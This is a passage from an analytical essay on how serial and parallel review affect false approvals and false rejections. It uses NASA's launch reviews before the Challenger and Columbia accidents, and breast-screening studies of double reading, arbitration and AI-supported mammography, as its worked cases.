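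A call for "more redundancy" is ambiguous when a review can make two kinds of error. NASA could add a reviewer in series, who can stop a launch, or a reviewer in parallel, who can authorise a launch that a colleague has refused. Both duplicate existing work, but the first makes unsafe launches less likely and needless postponements more likely, while the second does the opposite.

The same arithmetic applies to checks added after an accident. Suppose that each safety office clears 95% of safe launches and 10% of unsafe ones, and that their errors are independent. Three offices with vetoes clear 85.7% of safe launches and 1 in 1,000 unsafe ones. Five clear 77.4% of safe launches and 1 in 100,000 unsafe ones. The two extra offices stop nearly a tenth of the safe launches that the first three would have cleared. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the stakes and on how often proposed launches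 are unsafe. The gain in safety would be smaller if the offices tended to miss the same problems.

Heimann's sources include the presidential commission's report on the accident, an internal NASA report from 1983 on the agency's organisation, and a 1971 conference paper on its quality programme. These documents can establish who had the power to stop a launch and how that changed. They are weaker evidence that the changes caused the accident, since a single accident could also have happened under the older structure.

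Landau and Chisholm go further, writing that NASA's shift to efficiency "virtually guaranteed" Challenger's destruction. That seems too strong, for the same reason. Their remedy is to have independent experts search a design for possible failures, for example by starting with a disaster and working back to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it. The organisation can then add spares where a failure would be catastrophic, as Boeing did when it put three inertial navigation systems in the 747. If the experts only report what they find, they improve the evidence and could reduce both kinds of error. If they can also halt a launch, they are another veto, with the drawbacks that a veto brings.

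### Political pressure at NASA and the FDA

Heimann's *Acceptable Risks* (1997) compares NASA's human spaceflight programme with the regulation of medicines by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), particularly new AIDS therapies. Politicians tell such agencies not to hold back important technology and not to allow any major accident. In a review, Desveaux (2001) says the book centres on how an agency's structure and incentives affect its response to risk.

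Political pressure can change which error an agency fears more, even if its structure stays the same. In the earlier bell-curve example, a lone reviewer with a cut-off of 0 makes each error 15.9% of the time. Suppose half of the items are good, and officials come to expect three times as much blame for a false approval as for a false rejection. The cut-off that minimises their expected blame rises to 0.55. False approvals fall to 6.1%, but false rejections rise to 32.6%.

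Such a shift isn't always a mistake. When a disease is fatal and has no good treatment, rejecting a drug that works does more harm than usual, so campaigners who press the regulator to approve drugs faster may be correcting its priorities. The shift is harmful when the blame for an error is out of proportion to the harm it does. For instance, the victims of a dangerous drug may be easier to identify than people who died waiting for a useful one.

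Pressure to approve can also cancel the effect of a change in structure. Suppose an agency adds a second reviewer with a veto, but pressure leads both reviewers to lower their cut-offs to −1. Together they approve 25% of bad items, up from 15.9% with one reviewer and a cut-off of 0. An outsider who looked only at the organisation chart would conclude that the agency had become more careful.

### Repeated failures

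In *Repeated Failures in the Management of High Risk Technologies*, Heimann (2005) considers why organisations suffer the same kind of catastrophe more than once. He argues that political and organisational factors can trap them in "cycles of failure". Experience in several industries, he says, suggests that some theorists are wrong to hold that an organisation can, under the right conditions, manage a dangerous technology with little or no failure. His main examples are the losses of NASA's shuttles Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia.

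The two-error model offers one possible explanation for such a cycle. After an accident, an agency fears false approvals and adds checks. The delays and costs are obvious immediately, but nobody sees the accidents that the checks prevent. As the years pass, the checks look excessive and the agency relaxes them. Its safety record may stay good even if it has relaxed them too much. If the chance of losing a vehicle is 1 in 100 per launch, the agency has about a 61% chance of completing 50 launches without an accident. If the risk doubles, that chance is still about 36%.

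NASA's earlier history partly fits this pattern. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the agency's safety oversight before the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967, a "loose federation". Harry Jones of NASA writes in *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions* (2015) that the Apollo programme gave safety much more attention after the fire, but that the Challenger accident revealed neglect of safety. With so few accidents, it is hard to tell a cycle from a series of separate failures.

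Bendor and Kumar ask, more generally, when an agency that learns from its errors would reach the best balance between false approvals and false rejections. They find that it must become "stoic" in the face of errors. Even the best cut-off produces some of both, so an agency that changes its policy after every mistake will move away from the best policy whenever it finds it. This advice is difficult for an agency that has just lost a crew, and it is also risky, because an accident may be a sign that the policy was wrong.

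### Objections to treating agencies as circuits

The main objection to the engineering view in *Designing Agencies* (Gersen, 2011) is that an official, unlike a relay, might work less hard when another is doing the same job. Politicians often see only whether a policy succeeded or failed, so each of two overlapping agencies can leave the work to the other.

Suppose that a careful check finds any flaw, and that a reviewer minds the effort of checking one-tenth as much as the loss they expect if nobody checks. A lone reviewer will always check. If several reviewers haven't agreed whose job it is, each may check only some of the time. They have no reason to change how often they check when there is a one in ten chance that none of the others checks. With two reviewers, nobody checks 1% of the time. With three it is 3.2%, and with ten it is 7.7%. Each added reviewer makes the group less reliable,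 the reverse of Landau's calculation. Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?* makes a similar argument about legislation that several institutions can veto, but accepts that the problem usually doesn't arise. An organisation can avoid it by making one person responsible for each check.

Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) models agencies that choose their own policies and effort. Giving a task to several agencies can help a politician whose aims differ from theirs. Duplication helps less if even one agency broadly shares the politician's aims, and several agencies may then do worse than one because each relies on the others. So the case for duplication depends on whether the politician is worried about disloyalty or honest mistakes, a distinction that doesn't arise with relays.

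Gersen also mentions some advantages of overlap that circuit theory leaves out. Agencies may work harder if they have to compete for budgets, and an interest group has to spend more to win over several agencies than one. But overlapping agencies may also interpret the same law differently, leaving the courts to resolve the conflict, and they can burden the people they regulate. *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied public-private partnerships in China and found that contractors' compliance costs were higher where there was more redundancy.

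Independence is also harder to arrange for agencies than for components. Jones (2025) recommends that engineers prevent simultaneous failures by using parts from different manufacturers, keeping them apart, and avoiding shared control or power. Two government agencies usually get their money from the same legislature, so a budget cut can weaken both at once.

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticises two leading schools of organisational safety for confusing reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it meets its specification, but a system can be dangerous even when every part is reliable, because the specification may have left something out. If NASA gave ten officials the same incomplete checklist, all ten could complete it correctly and still approve an unsafe launch.

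## The launch reviews before Challenger and Columbia

Formally, NASA used serial review for its shuttle launches. In Heimann's theory, each review in such a chain is a separate safeguard. But a reviewer with the power to reject a launch adds to the reviews below only if they also know about the problems that worried people at those levels and are free to act on them.

Two investigations make it possible to check whether NASA's reviewers met these conditions. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) reported in 1986, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board published its *Report Volume I* in 2003. NASA lost two of its first 113 shuttle missions, and the investigations studied those two losses. Neither counted the unsafe launches that the reviews stopped or the safe ones they delayed. Their reports therefore can't supply the reviewers'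 approval rates, but they do document what each reviewer knew.

### From the contractors to headquarters

NASA managed the shuttle at four levels. The contractors who built the parts were at Level IV. Project managers at NASA's centres supervised them at Level III. The Marshall centre in Alabama was responsible for the booster rockets. The manager of the whole shuttle programme, at the Johnson centre in Houston, was Level II, and headquarters was Level I.

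The Flight Readiness Review moved up through these levels. Contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready to fly. Level III managers reviewed the certificates, added their own endorsements and passed them to Level II. About two weeks before launch, the head of space flight at headquarters chaired a final conference. An exhibit from the Commission's hearings lists seven successive boards for the boosters alone, plus another review the day before launch. From 48 hours before launch until after landing, a Mission Management Team was responsible for the flight.

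These reviewers could and did stop launches, at least over dangers they recognised. On 27 January 1986, the Mission Management Team called off Challenger's launch because of crosswinds. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA also suspended flights, sometimes for months, over problems such as faulty wiring.

### What headquarters knew about the O-rings

Challenger was lost because hot gas escaped through a booster joint sealed by rubber O-rings. Since December 1982, NASA had listed the joint as "Criticality 1", meaning it had no backup and its failure could destroy the shuttle. The Commission found that engineers had seen damage or leakage at such joints on only one of the first nine flights, but on more than half of the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's last.

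In 1985, hot gas damaged both O-rings in a related joint during a flight. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, then imposed a *launch constraint*, a formal notice of a safety problem serious enough to justify not launching. He waived it for the next six flights in a row. Jesse Moore, who headed space flight at Level I, and Arnold Aldrich, the Level II programme manager, did not know about the constraint or the waivers. NASA's rules required project offices to tell Level II about launch constraints, but Marshall didn't.

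Mulloy could both impose the launch constraint and waive it, and he waived it six times in a row. If each waiver had been an independent decision with an even chance of going either way, six in a row would happen less than 2% of the time, so the waivers look more like a single decision applied six times.

Most of the other channels for getting information about the joint to the upper levels had stopped working. In 1983, NASA dropped the requirement for Level III to report flight safety problems to Level II. None of Marshall's monthly problem reports from 1984 and 1985 went to Level II managers. Engineers from Marshall and Morton Thiokol, the contractor for the booster motors, were testing the seals together, but they didn't report to Level II either.

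Moore did hear about some O-ring damage in 1985. Managers told him they had dealt with it by raising the pressure in a leak test. The Commission concluded that the higher pressure was probably a cause of the damage, because it blew holes in the putty that protected the O-rings. Moore had the power to stop the next flight, but the managers' explanation gave him a reason to approve it.

Neither Thiokol's certificate for Challenger's last flight nor the endorsement that Mulloy signed mentioned the O-ring problem. Mulloy testified that everyone had known about the problem and that the records would show it, but the Commission found no mention of it in several inches of paper from the entire chain of reviews for that flight.

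### How a chain can act as a single reviewer

Suppose three reviewers from the running example judge launches, but only the first sees the engineering data. The other two receive a file that omits the flaw, so they can't tell an unsafe launch from a safe one, and each approves 90% of the launches that reach them. The table compares this chain with one whose reviewers all see the data and err independently.

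| Arrangement | Safe launches approved | Unsafe launches approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% |
| Three reviewers, all with the data | 72.9% | 0.8% |
| Three reviewers, only the first with the data | 72.9% | 16.2% |

The two later reviewers still reject some launches, but they reject safe and unsafe ones at the same rate, so they cause delays without making an approved launch any more likely to be safe. If they approved everything the first reviewer approved, the chain would have that reviewer's approval rates, as it would if all three reviewers' errors were perfectly correlated. In either case, adding more reviewers at the top would not make approved launches safer.

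NASA's upper levels were in this position with the O-rings, though not with every hazard. A US House committee, which the Board quotes, concluded in 1986 that the readiness reviews had worked as NASA designed them. The committee thought the reviews could not replace engineering analysis or stop a flight over a design flaw that project managers had already accepted.

Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known about the contractor's concerns. Such statements are weak evidence, because it is easy to say after an accident that one would have prevented it. But they suggest that some people at NASA might have used their veto if they had received the information.

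### The contractor's veto

After the launch team postponed Challenger's flight to 28 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the night would be unusually cold. They feared that cold O-rings would harden and seal the joint too slowly. That evening, a teleconference linked 34 people at Thiokol in Utah, at Marshall and at the launch site in Florida. Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any previous flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C).

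This recommendation was effectively a veto. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by it but would not launch over the contractor's objections. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Engineers Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch. A senior vice president then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the final decision, and at about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launching.

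The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Mulloy denied telling them to reconsider. The technical evidence was less clear than it looks in hindsight. Gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly had no data to quantify the danger when NASA's managers asked him to.

But inconclusive evidence should normally have counted against launching. Lund testified that Thiokol usually had to prove its rocket was ready, whereas that evening its managers were trying to prove it would fail. Shifting the burden of proof in this way lowers a reviewer's cut-off. In the earlier bell-curve example, lowering the cut-off from 0 to −1, so that the reviewer rejects only items that look clearly bad, raises the share of bad items approved from 15.9% to 50%.

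The people above Marshall did not hear about the argument. Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 p.m. and discussed the ships that would recover the boosters, but not the O-rings. Mulloy considered the O-rings a Level III matter that Thiokol and Marshall had resolved. Marshall's director heard a brief account at 5 a.m., but he was not in the launch decision chain. Moore, Aldrich and Thomas testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

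By then, the contractor's position had been reduced to a single yes, even though most of its engineers opposed the launch. Sah and Stiglitz's defence of yes-or-no reports hardly applies here, since someone could have told Aldrich in one sentence that Thiokol had first recommended against launching and that its engineers still disagreed.

Nobody had invited NASA's safety staff to the teleconference, and the Mission Management Team had no safety representative. The safety staff's independence was also doubtful. The Commission found that the head of reliability and quality assurance at Marshall reported to the director who oversaw development of the shuttle hardware.

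### Rockwell's ambiguous objection

The cold night also left ice on parts of the launch tower. Rockwell, the contractor for the shuttle orbiter, worried that pieces of ice might hit the tiles that protected the orbiter from heat. Rocco Petrone, the head of Rockwell's space division, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it was unsafe to launch.

At the Mission Management Team's 9 a.m. meeting, a Rockwell manager said the company could not assure NASA that it was safe to fly. NASA's own engineers had told Aldrich that the ice would miss the orbiter. He noted that the Rockwell manager had not insisted on stopping the launch, and decided to go ahead. Another Rockwell manager at the meeting believed Aldrich understood that the company was not endorsing the launch.

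A contractor who says "we cannot assure you that it is safe" blocks a launch that needs every contractor's approval, but not one that goes ahead unless a contractor vetoes it. The two rules give the same result only when every contractor answers with a clear yes or no. NASA could have avoided the confusion by asking each contractor for such an answer and treating any other as a no, though this would have caused some unnecessary delays.

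The Commission found that the ice did not cause the accident and that Rockwell's recommendation had been ambiguous. It still considered the decision to launch questionable, because NASA again seemed to require a contractor to prove that launching was unsafe.

### The foam that everyone knew about

Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam came off Columbia's external fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and struck the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February 2003, hot gas entered the wing through the damaged area and destroyed the shuttle.

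The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted seven flights, including Columbia's last, on which foam had come off the same part of the tank. That was about 10% of the flights with usable images. In October 2002, a large piece of foam damaged one of the boosters of the shuttle Atlantis. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying this as an "In-Flight Anomaly", which would have required somebody to fix the problem or prove it was harmless before the next launch.

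The programme's managers could have classified the missing foam as an "In-Flight Anomaly", which would have held up a launch. They instead asked the tank project to look into the cause by a date after the next scheduled launch, and later postponed that deadline until after Columbia's flight too.

Senior officials discussed the foam on 31 October, at the readiness review for the next flight. The tank project's manager argued that it was safe to fly, partly on the mistaken ground that the design of the foam ramp had not changed. NASA's headquarters safety office put the chance of losing foam from that area at 1%, although the Board's count implies about 10%. After the head of safety questioned the case, the participants relabelled the foam from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to an "accepted risk" and approved the flight.

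The upper levels had not received the information they needed about the O-rings, but senior reviewers did see the foam problem and approved the flight based on a poor argument. They had no better evidence because NASA had never tested what foam from this part of the tank would do to the front edge of a wing. Linda Ham, who attended the October review, chaired the Mission Management Team during Columbia's flight. The Board reports that after the foam hit Columbia, she looked up the earlier argument for flying and called it "lousy" in an email.

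Nobody discussed the foam at the readiness review for Columbia's flight. The rules didn't require it, because the managers had not classified the October incident as an anomaly.

### Three requests for a picture

After the launch, engineers who had seen video of the foam strike wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit. The Board identified three requests, one on the second day of the flight and two on the sixth. None produced a picture. One manager began to arrange images, but Ham had the effort stopped. Managers asked who had a "mandatory requirement" for the pictures instead of asking why engineers wanted them.

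The mission's managers could block all three requests for images, so each request was in series with the same people, even though the three might look like parallel review. Unlike a veto on a launch, which protects the crew, a veto on a request for evidence makes it easier for a false approval to stand. The engineers had to show that the shuttle was in danger before they could get the images that might have shown it.

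Engineers analyzed the foam strike on Columbia without pictures, and much of the uncertainty in their analysis was lost as it passed up to managers. They used a computer model called Crater, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was meant for. Crater predicted damage deeper than the heat tiles, but the engineers judged that it overestimated the damage. They spent 40 minutes briefing the group that supported the Mission Management Team. The Board found that the subject was only a three-minute discussion topic when it reached the team itself.

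Photographs might not have shown whether the wing was damaged. When the Board asked NASA how it could have saved the crew, NASA assumed the images would be inconclusive and astronauts would have to inspect the wing on a spacewalk. It concluded that another shuttle, Atlantis, could conceivably have reached the crew in time if managers had established the damage within the first week. The rescue would have been difficult and would have exposed a second crew to the same foam problem. Even so, the possible benefit of taking the pictures far outweighed the effort.

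Safety staff had been missing from the key discussions before Challenger's launch. During Columbia's flight they attended the meetings but mostly kept quiet. When a colleague asked NASA's highest-ranking safety official about the images, he deferred to the programme's managers. This may be partly because the programme paid for much of the safety work that was supposed to check it. The Board also found that one official at the Johnson centre held four overlapping roles, and that he organised a pre-launch safety assessment that covered his own activities.

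### Vaughan's explanation

In *NASA Revisited*, the sociologist Vaughan (2006) explains both accidents by what she calls the *normalization of deviance*. Before Challenger, NASA accepted a small amount of O-ring damage that the design didn't allow for, then accepted more and more, until flying with damaged O-rings seemed routine. Vaughan had developed this idea in a book about Challenger, and she saw the same pattern in the history of foam loss before Columbia.

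The Board adopted Vaughan's explanation, but she worked for the Board and wrote a chapter of its report, so this was not independent confirmation. The Board's documentary evidence is more persuasive. NASA had classified every earlier known loss of foam from this area as an anomaly, but declined to do so in October 2002, after a large piece damaged a booster.

A run of harmless incidents can make a danger look smaller than it is. If one in ten losses of foam from this area would destroy the shuttle, there would still be a 53% chance that all six known losses before Columbia's last flight would do no serious harm. Six safe landings were therefore weak evidence about whether the seventh loss would be fatal. NASA also judged launches one at a time, comparing each with recent flights, so it never decided separately whether to allow a gradual increase in the damage it accepted.

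Unlike NASA's chain of review levels, Vaughan's account explains why managers tolerated more damage as the years passed, and why Level III managers, who had far more of the O-ring data than headquarters, believed the joint was safe enough. If missing information had been the only problem, the officials who discussed the foam in October 2002 should have been much more worried.

The review structure explains more about the last hours before Challenger's launch. Thiokol's engineers had not come to see a launch at 26°F as normal. They objected, and at first so did their company. The launch went ahead because their managers could overrule them and because the people above Marshall heard only the company's final answer. Similarly, the engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia were worried about the foam, but they could get the pictures only through managers who did not share their concern.

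The two explanations suggest different remedies. If warnings weren't reaching the top, NASA needed to require lower levels to pass on waivers and disagreements. If everyone had become used to the damage, reporting more of it might have changed little, and NASA needed someone to compare each flight with the original design instead of the previous flight. It probably needed both, because years of approvals had given reviewers at every level the same reason to think the foam was harmless, and a chain of reviewers is poor at catching errors they all share.

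### The price of waiting

A launch that NASA wrongly postpones can usually happen later. When Thiokol's engineers first raised their concerns about Challenger, on an early evening call, they suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon. But later that night they recommended against any launch below 53°F. Mulloy objected that such a limit might keep the shuttle on the ground until April.

Suppose that losing a shuttle and its crew is 10,000 times as bad as a one-day delay. A one-day wait is then worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a loss by more than 0.01 percentage points. If each day of delay is equally bad, a wait of about two months is worthwhile only if it reduces that chance by more than about 0.6 points. Through the Columbia accident, 1.8% of shuttle flights ended in a loss, so even the longer wait could have been justified if the cold added a substantial risk. Still, the longer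 wait needed a larger reduction in risk to justify it than the original proposal did, so Mulloy had some reason to ask for better evidence.

Delays can also affect other missions. The Board found that if the flight after the October foam strike had slipped beyond early December, a crew on the International Space Station would have exceeded its 180-day limit in orbit. NASA would also have missed its target date for launching a new section of the station. To the Board, this schedule appeared to have influenced the decision to fly before anyone had explained the foam loss.

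A postponed launch, like a resubmitted proposal, comes up for approval again, so an unsafe launch gets another chance to pass. This does little harm if waiting removes the danger. A launch on a warm day is in effect a different item from a launch on a freezing one. But the faulty joint and the loose foam were risks on every flight, whatever the weather. Even a review that usually stopped flights with such a flaw would probably let one through eventually. Postponing a launch by a day can't correct a design flaw, and grounding the shuttle until engineers correct it costs far more.

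### A technical authority outside the programme

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for the shuttle's costs or schedule. The authority would check each launch's readiness itself, adding another veto. Only the authority could waive technical requirements, and it would decide what counted as an anomaly.

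The powers over waivers and anomalies might matter more than the extra veto. If such an authority had controlled waivers in 1985, Mulloy could not have lifted the launch constraint on his own. If it had classified the foam strike of October 2002 as an anomaly, the programme would have had to resolve it before flying again. Both powers would apply to specific known problems, so they should delay fewer safe launches than making the whole review stricter would.

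A task force had made a simpler proposal in 2002, that an independent safety office hold one of three "keys" to every launch. The Board did not think this was perfect, but it agreed that someone outside the programme should be able to stop a launch. In its discussion of accident theories, the Board also warned that extra layers of protection can make an organisation more complex and are not always the best choice.

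As evidence that independence helps, the Board cited the Aerospace Corporation, a non-NASA organisation that checks rockets for the US Air Force and faces no pressure over cost or schedule. Launches it was involved in failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. Part of the difference may be due to the Air Force using better rockets or spending more on preparing them. The figures also don't include the number of sound launches that the extra checks delayed.

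The Board also admired the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, which requires managers to hear minority opinions and, when nobody disagrees, to examine the decision critically themselves. At the end of the Challenger teleconference, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed with the recommendation to launch, and nobody spoke. Under the Navy's approach, that silence would have been a reason to ask more questions, especially as Thiokol had opposed the launch an hour earlier.

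An independent authority would still need its own evidence. During its investigation, the Board tested how well the wing's front edge could withstand foam strikes, which NASA had not done before the accident. Even a fully independent official could easily have approved the flight if they had relied on the tank project's October 2002 presentation.

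## Measured results in breast screening and fund management

Breast screening programmes test many women and track who later turns out to have cancer, so they can show how many good items a veto rejects, which the investigations of NASA's launch reviews could not.

In breast screening programmes, radiologists read X-ray images of women who have no symptoms. Clearing a woman is an approval, and recalling her for more tests is a rejection. A missed cancer is a false approval, and the recall of a healthy woman is a false rejection. Doctors call the share of cancers that lead to a recall the *sensitivity* (1 − p2) and the share of healthy women who are cleared the *specificity* (p1).

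European programmes usually have two radiologists read each scan. If either can trigger a recall, a woman is cleared only when both approve, so clearance is a chain of approvals. Many programmes send flagged scans to a consensus or arbitration panel, which can clear a woman whom a reader wanted to recall. The panel doesn't review scans that both readers cleared, so it works like an appeal-only stage.

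### One reader or two

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 Dutch scans. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the other's result, and either could trigger a recall. The first reader recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second reader recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer.

The first reader recalled 3.8 healthy women for each cancer found. The second reader, who could only add recalls, recalled another 6.5 for each additional cancer. As in the running example, the ratio is higher for the second reader because the first has already caught most of the cancers. Ignoring the cost of the second reading, the second reader is worthwhile if missing a cancer does more than 6.5 times as much harm as needlessly recalling a healthy woman. That seems very likely for a dangerous cancer.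 But 59% of the invasive cancers that only the second reader found were low-grade, compared with 40% of the first reader's, and some slow-growing cancers would never have harmed the patient.

The two readers shared many of their errors. The first reader missed 250 of 866 cancers, counting those that came to light before the next screening round, and the second reader caught 82 of the 250. An equally able second reader with independent errors would have caught about 178, but would also have recalled about 2,260 more healthy women instead of 530. If the two readers were equally able, their errors had a correlation of about 0.54 on women with cancer and 0.77 on healthy women. Some of the 0.54 correlation comes from cancers that weren't visible on the scan. Because the readers agreed more closely about healthy women, the second reader added about 6.5 needless recalls per extra cancer found, compared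 with nearly 13 if their errors had been independent.

In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009) applied several rules to the same 106,093 scans. Radiographers, who take the images, also read them.

| Rule | Women recalled | Cancers found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 1,315 | 492 | 63.9% |
| Two radiologists, who discuss splits | 1,448 | 528 | 68.6% |
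| Two radiologists, either can recall | 1,473 | 530 | 68.8% |
| Two radiologists and two radiographers, any positive reading leads to recall | about 2,160 | 592 | 76.9% |

Adding a second radiologist who could insist on a recall led to about 3 needless recalls for each extra cancer detected. Adding the radiographers to the two radiologists who discussed their disagreements led to about 10. Discussion made little difference, probably because either radiologist could still insist on a recall afterwards. The second radiologists weren't fully blinded to the first radiologist's verdict, which may have made their readings less independent.

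The choice of radiologist seems to matter at least as much as the choice of rule. The eight radiologists' individual sensitivities ranged from 51.5% to 75.0%. That range is wider than the gap between any two rows of the table, although some of it is due to chance.

### Arbitration as an appeal stage

A panel that can overrule a reader has a larger effect. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*, reviewed 815 split cases from one British unit. Consensus meetings recalled 312 of the women, and 40 of them had cancer. If either reader could have insisted on a recall, the unit would have recalled the other 503 women too.

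According to *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography*, which pools 17 comparisons of single and double reading, double reading generally increases the numbers of cancers found and women recalled, but with arbitration it raises the odds of finding a cancer by 2% to 15% and lowers the odds of recall by 4% to 8%. The effect on recalls varied considerably between studies. In a Danish study of 257,671 scans, *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the first reader alone had a sensitivity of 63.7% and a specificity of 97.8%, compared with 73.9% and 97.9% for double reading with arbitration.

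Committee theory predicts this pattern, because arbitrating split cases is similar to calling a third reviewer when two disagree, which can reduce both kinds of error. Arbitrators may also do better because they are more experienced or spend longer on each case.

Arbitration still misses some cancers that a strict chain would catch. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening including arbitration*, used scans of 45,602 women from two London centres, with over three years of follow-up. They took the original readers' verdicts and had new pairs of readers arbitrate the flagged cases. Had every flag led to a recall, the two original readers would have recalled 403 of the 723 women with cancer and 8.7% of healthy women. After arbitration, the figures were 347 and 3.5%. The arbitrators therefore spared about 42 healthy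 women for each cancer they let through. (The 723 include many cancers that appeared years later, so the low sensitivity doesn't mean that the readers were careless.)

The London centres also provide some evidence that readers adjust their standards to the review structure. One centre sends only split cases to arbitration, while the other sends every recall. At least one reader flagged 6.4% of healthy women at the first centre and 11.2% at the second. After arbitration, the centres recalled 3.6% and 3.4%. Warren and colleagues attribute the difference before arbitration to the arbitration practices. It makes sense for readers to flag more scans if a panel will check all of them, though the two centres may also differ in other ways.

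### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial tested breast screening in which the number of readers depends on an AI system's risk estimate. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The AI gave each scan a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score. On scans that scored 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were supposed to look at only after reading the scan without them. For roughly the riskiest 1% of scans, radiologists were told to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.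 In both groups, readers could refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. An *interval cancer* is one that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. The table combines results from both articles.

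| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False-positive recalls | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |

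AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. The trial's main purpose was to check that AI support did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met this criterion, but the reduction was not statistically significant.

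The increase in sensitivity needs careful interpretation. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. We would expect a much larger fall if all the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years. Many would probably have been discovered later or never, and chance may explain part of the gap. Finding a cancer early can still save a life. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and some were aggressive types. The lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, a particular concern for overtreatment, did not increase, but low-grade invasive cancers rose from 67 to 100.

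The trial used one AI product and one make of scanner in a programme that already recalled few women, so results elsewhere may differ.

### Structure or a better detector?

MASAI removed the second reader from more than nine scans in ten. That change alone should have led radiologists to recall fewer women and miss more cancers. They found more cancers instead, so the AI's help must have outweighed the loss of the second reader.

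The trial can't show which part of the AI's help mattered most. The marks gave radiologists new evidence. The scores indicated how common cancer was among similar scans, and the researchers hoped this would make radiologists slower to recall low-risk women and quicker to recall high-risk ones. The AI also reserved second readings for the scans most likely to show cancer, and a second veto is most useful when many of the items are bad.

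Studies that kept two readers help to separate these effects, although they used different software and designs. Hernström and colleagues cite a Spanish study in which AI supported both readers. Compared with earlier screening, detection rose from 5.7 to 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women, and the recall rate rose from 6.2% to 6.6%. In another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, AI replaced one of the two radiologists, which raised detection by only 4%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. So AI may help more by improving a radiologist's reading than by giving a separate verdict, but two studies in different countries aren't enough to establish that.

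Warren and colleagues kept the same structure but replaced the second human reader with an AI system from Google. They measured results before and after arbitration.

| Readers | Stage | Women with cancer recalled | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | Before arbitration | 403 (55.7%) | 8.7% |
| One human and AI | Before arbitration | 473 (65.4%) | 11.8% |
| Two humans | After arbitration | 347 (48.0%) | 3.5% |
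| One human and AI | After arbitration | 356 (49.2%) | 3.2% |

Before arbitration, the pair with the AI flagged 70 more cancers, along with many more healthy women. After arbitration, the advantage was only 9 cancers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The arbitrators had overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer. They sometimes had good reason, because in 36 of the 84 cases where experts had marked the cancer's position, the AI had marked the wrong place. In 24 others, it had marked only the cancer.

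A better detector may therefore achieve little if the next stage discards its extra findings. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found that an AI second reader raised detection by 18% to 20% before arbitration. The London results suggest that much of such a gain could disappear before women receive a decision. Warren and colleagues estimate that the AI still cut reading time by 40%, even though arbitrations rose by 53%.

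#### AI as a safety net

AI can also audit approvals by checking scans that a radiologist has just cleared. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 461,818 women in Germany, 260,739 of whom had at least one reader who used AI. The software prompted radiologists to reconsider only the cleared scans that the AI rated highly suspicious, and showed them where the problem might be.

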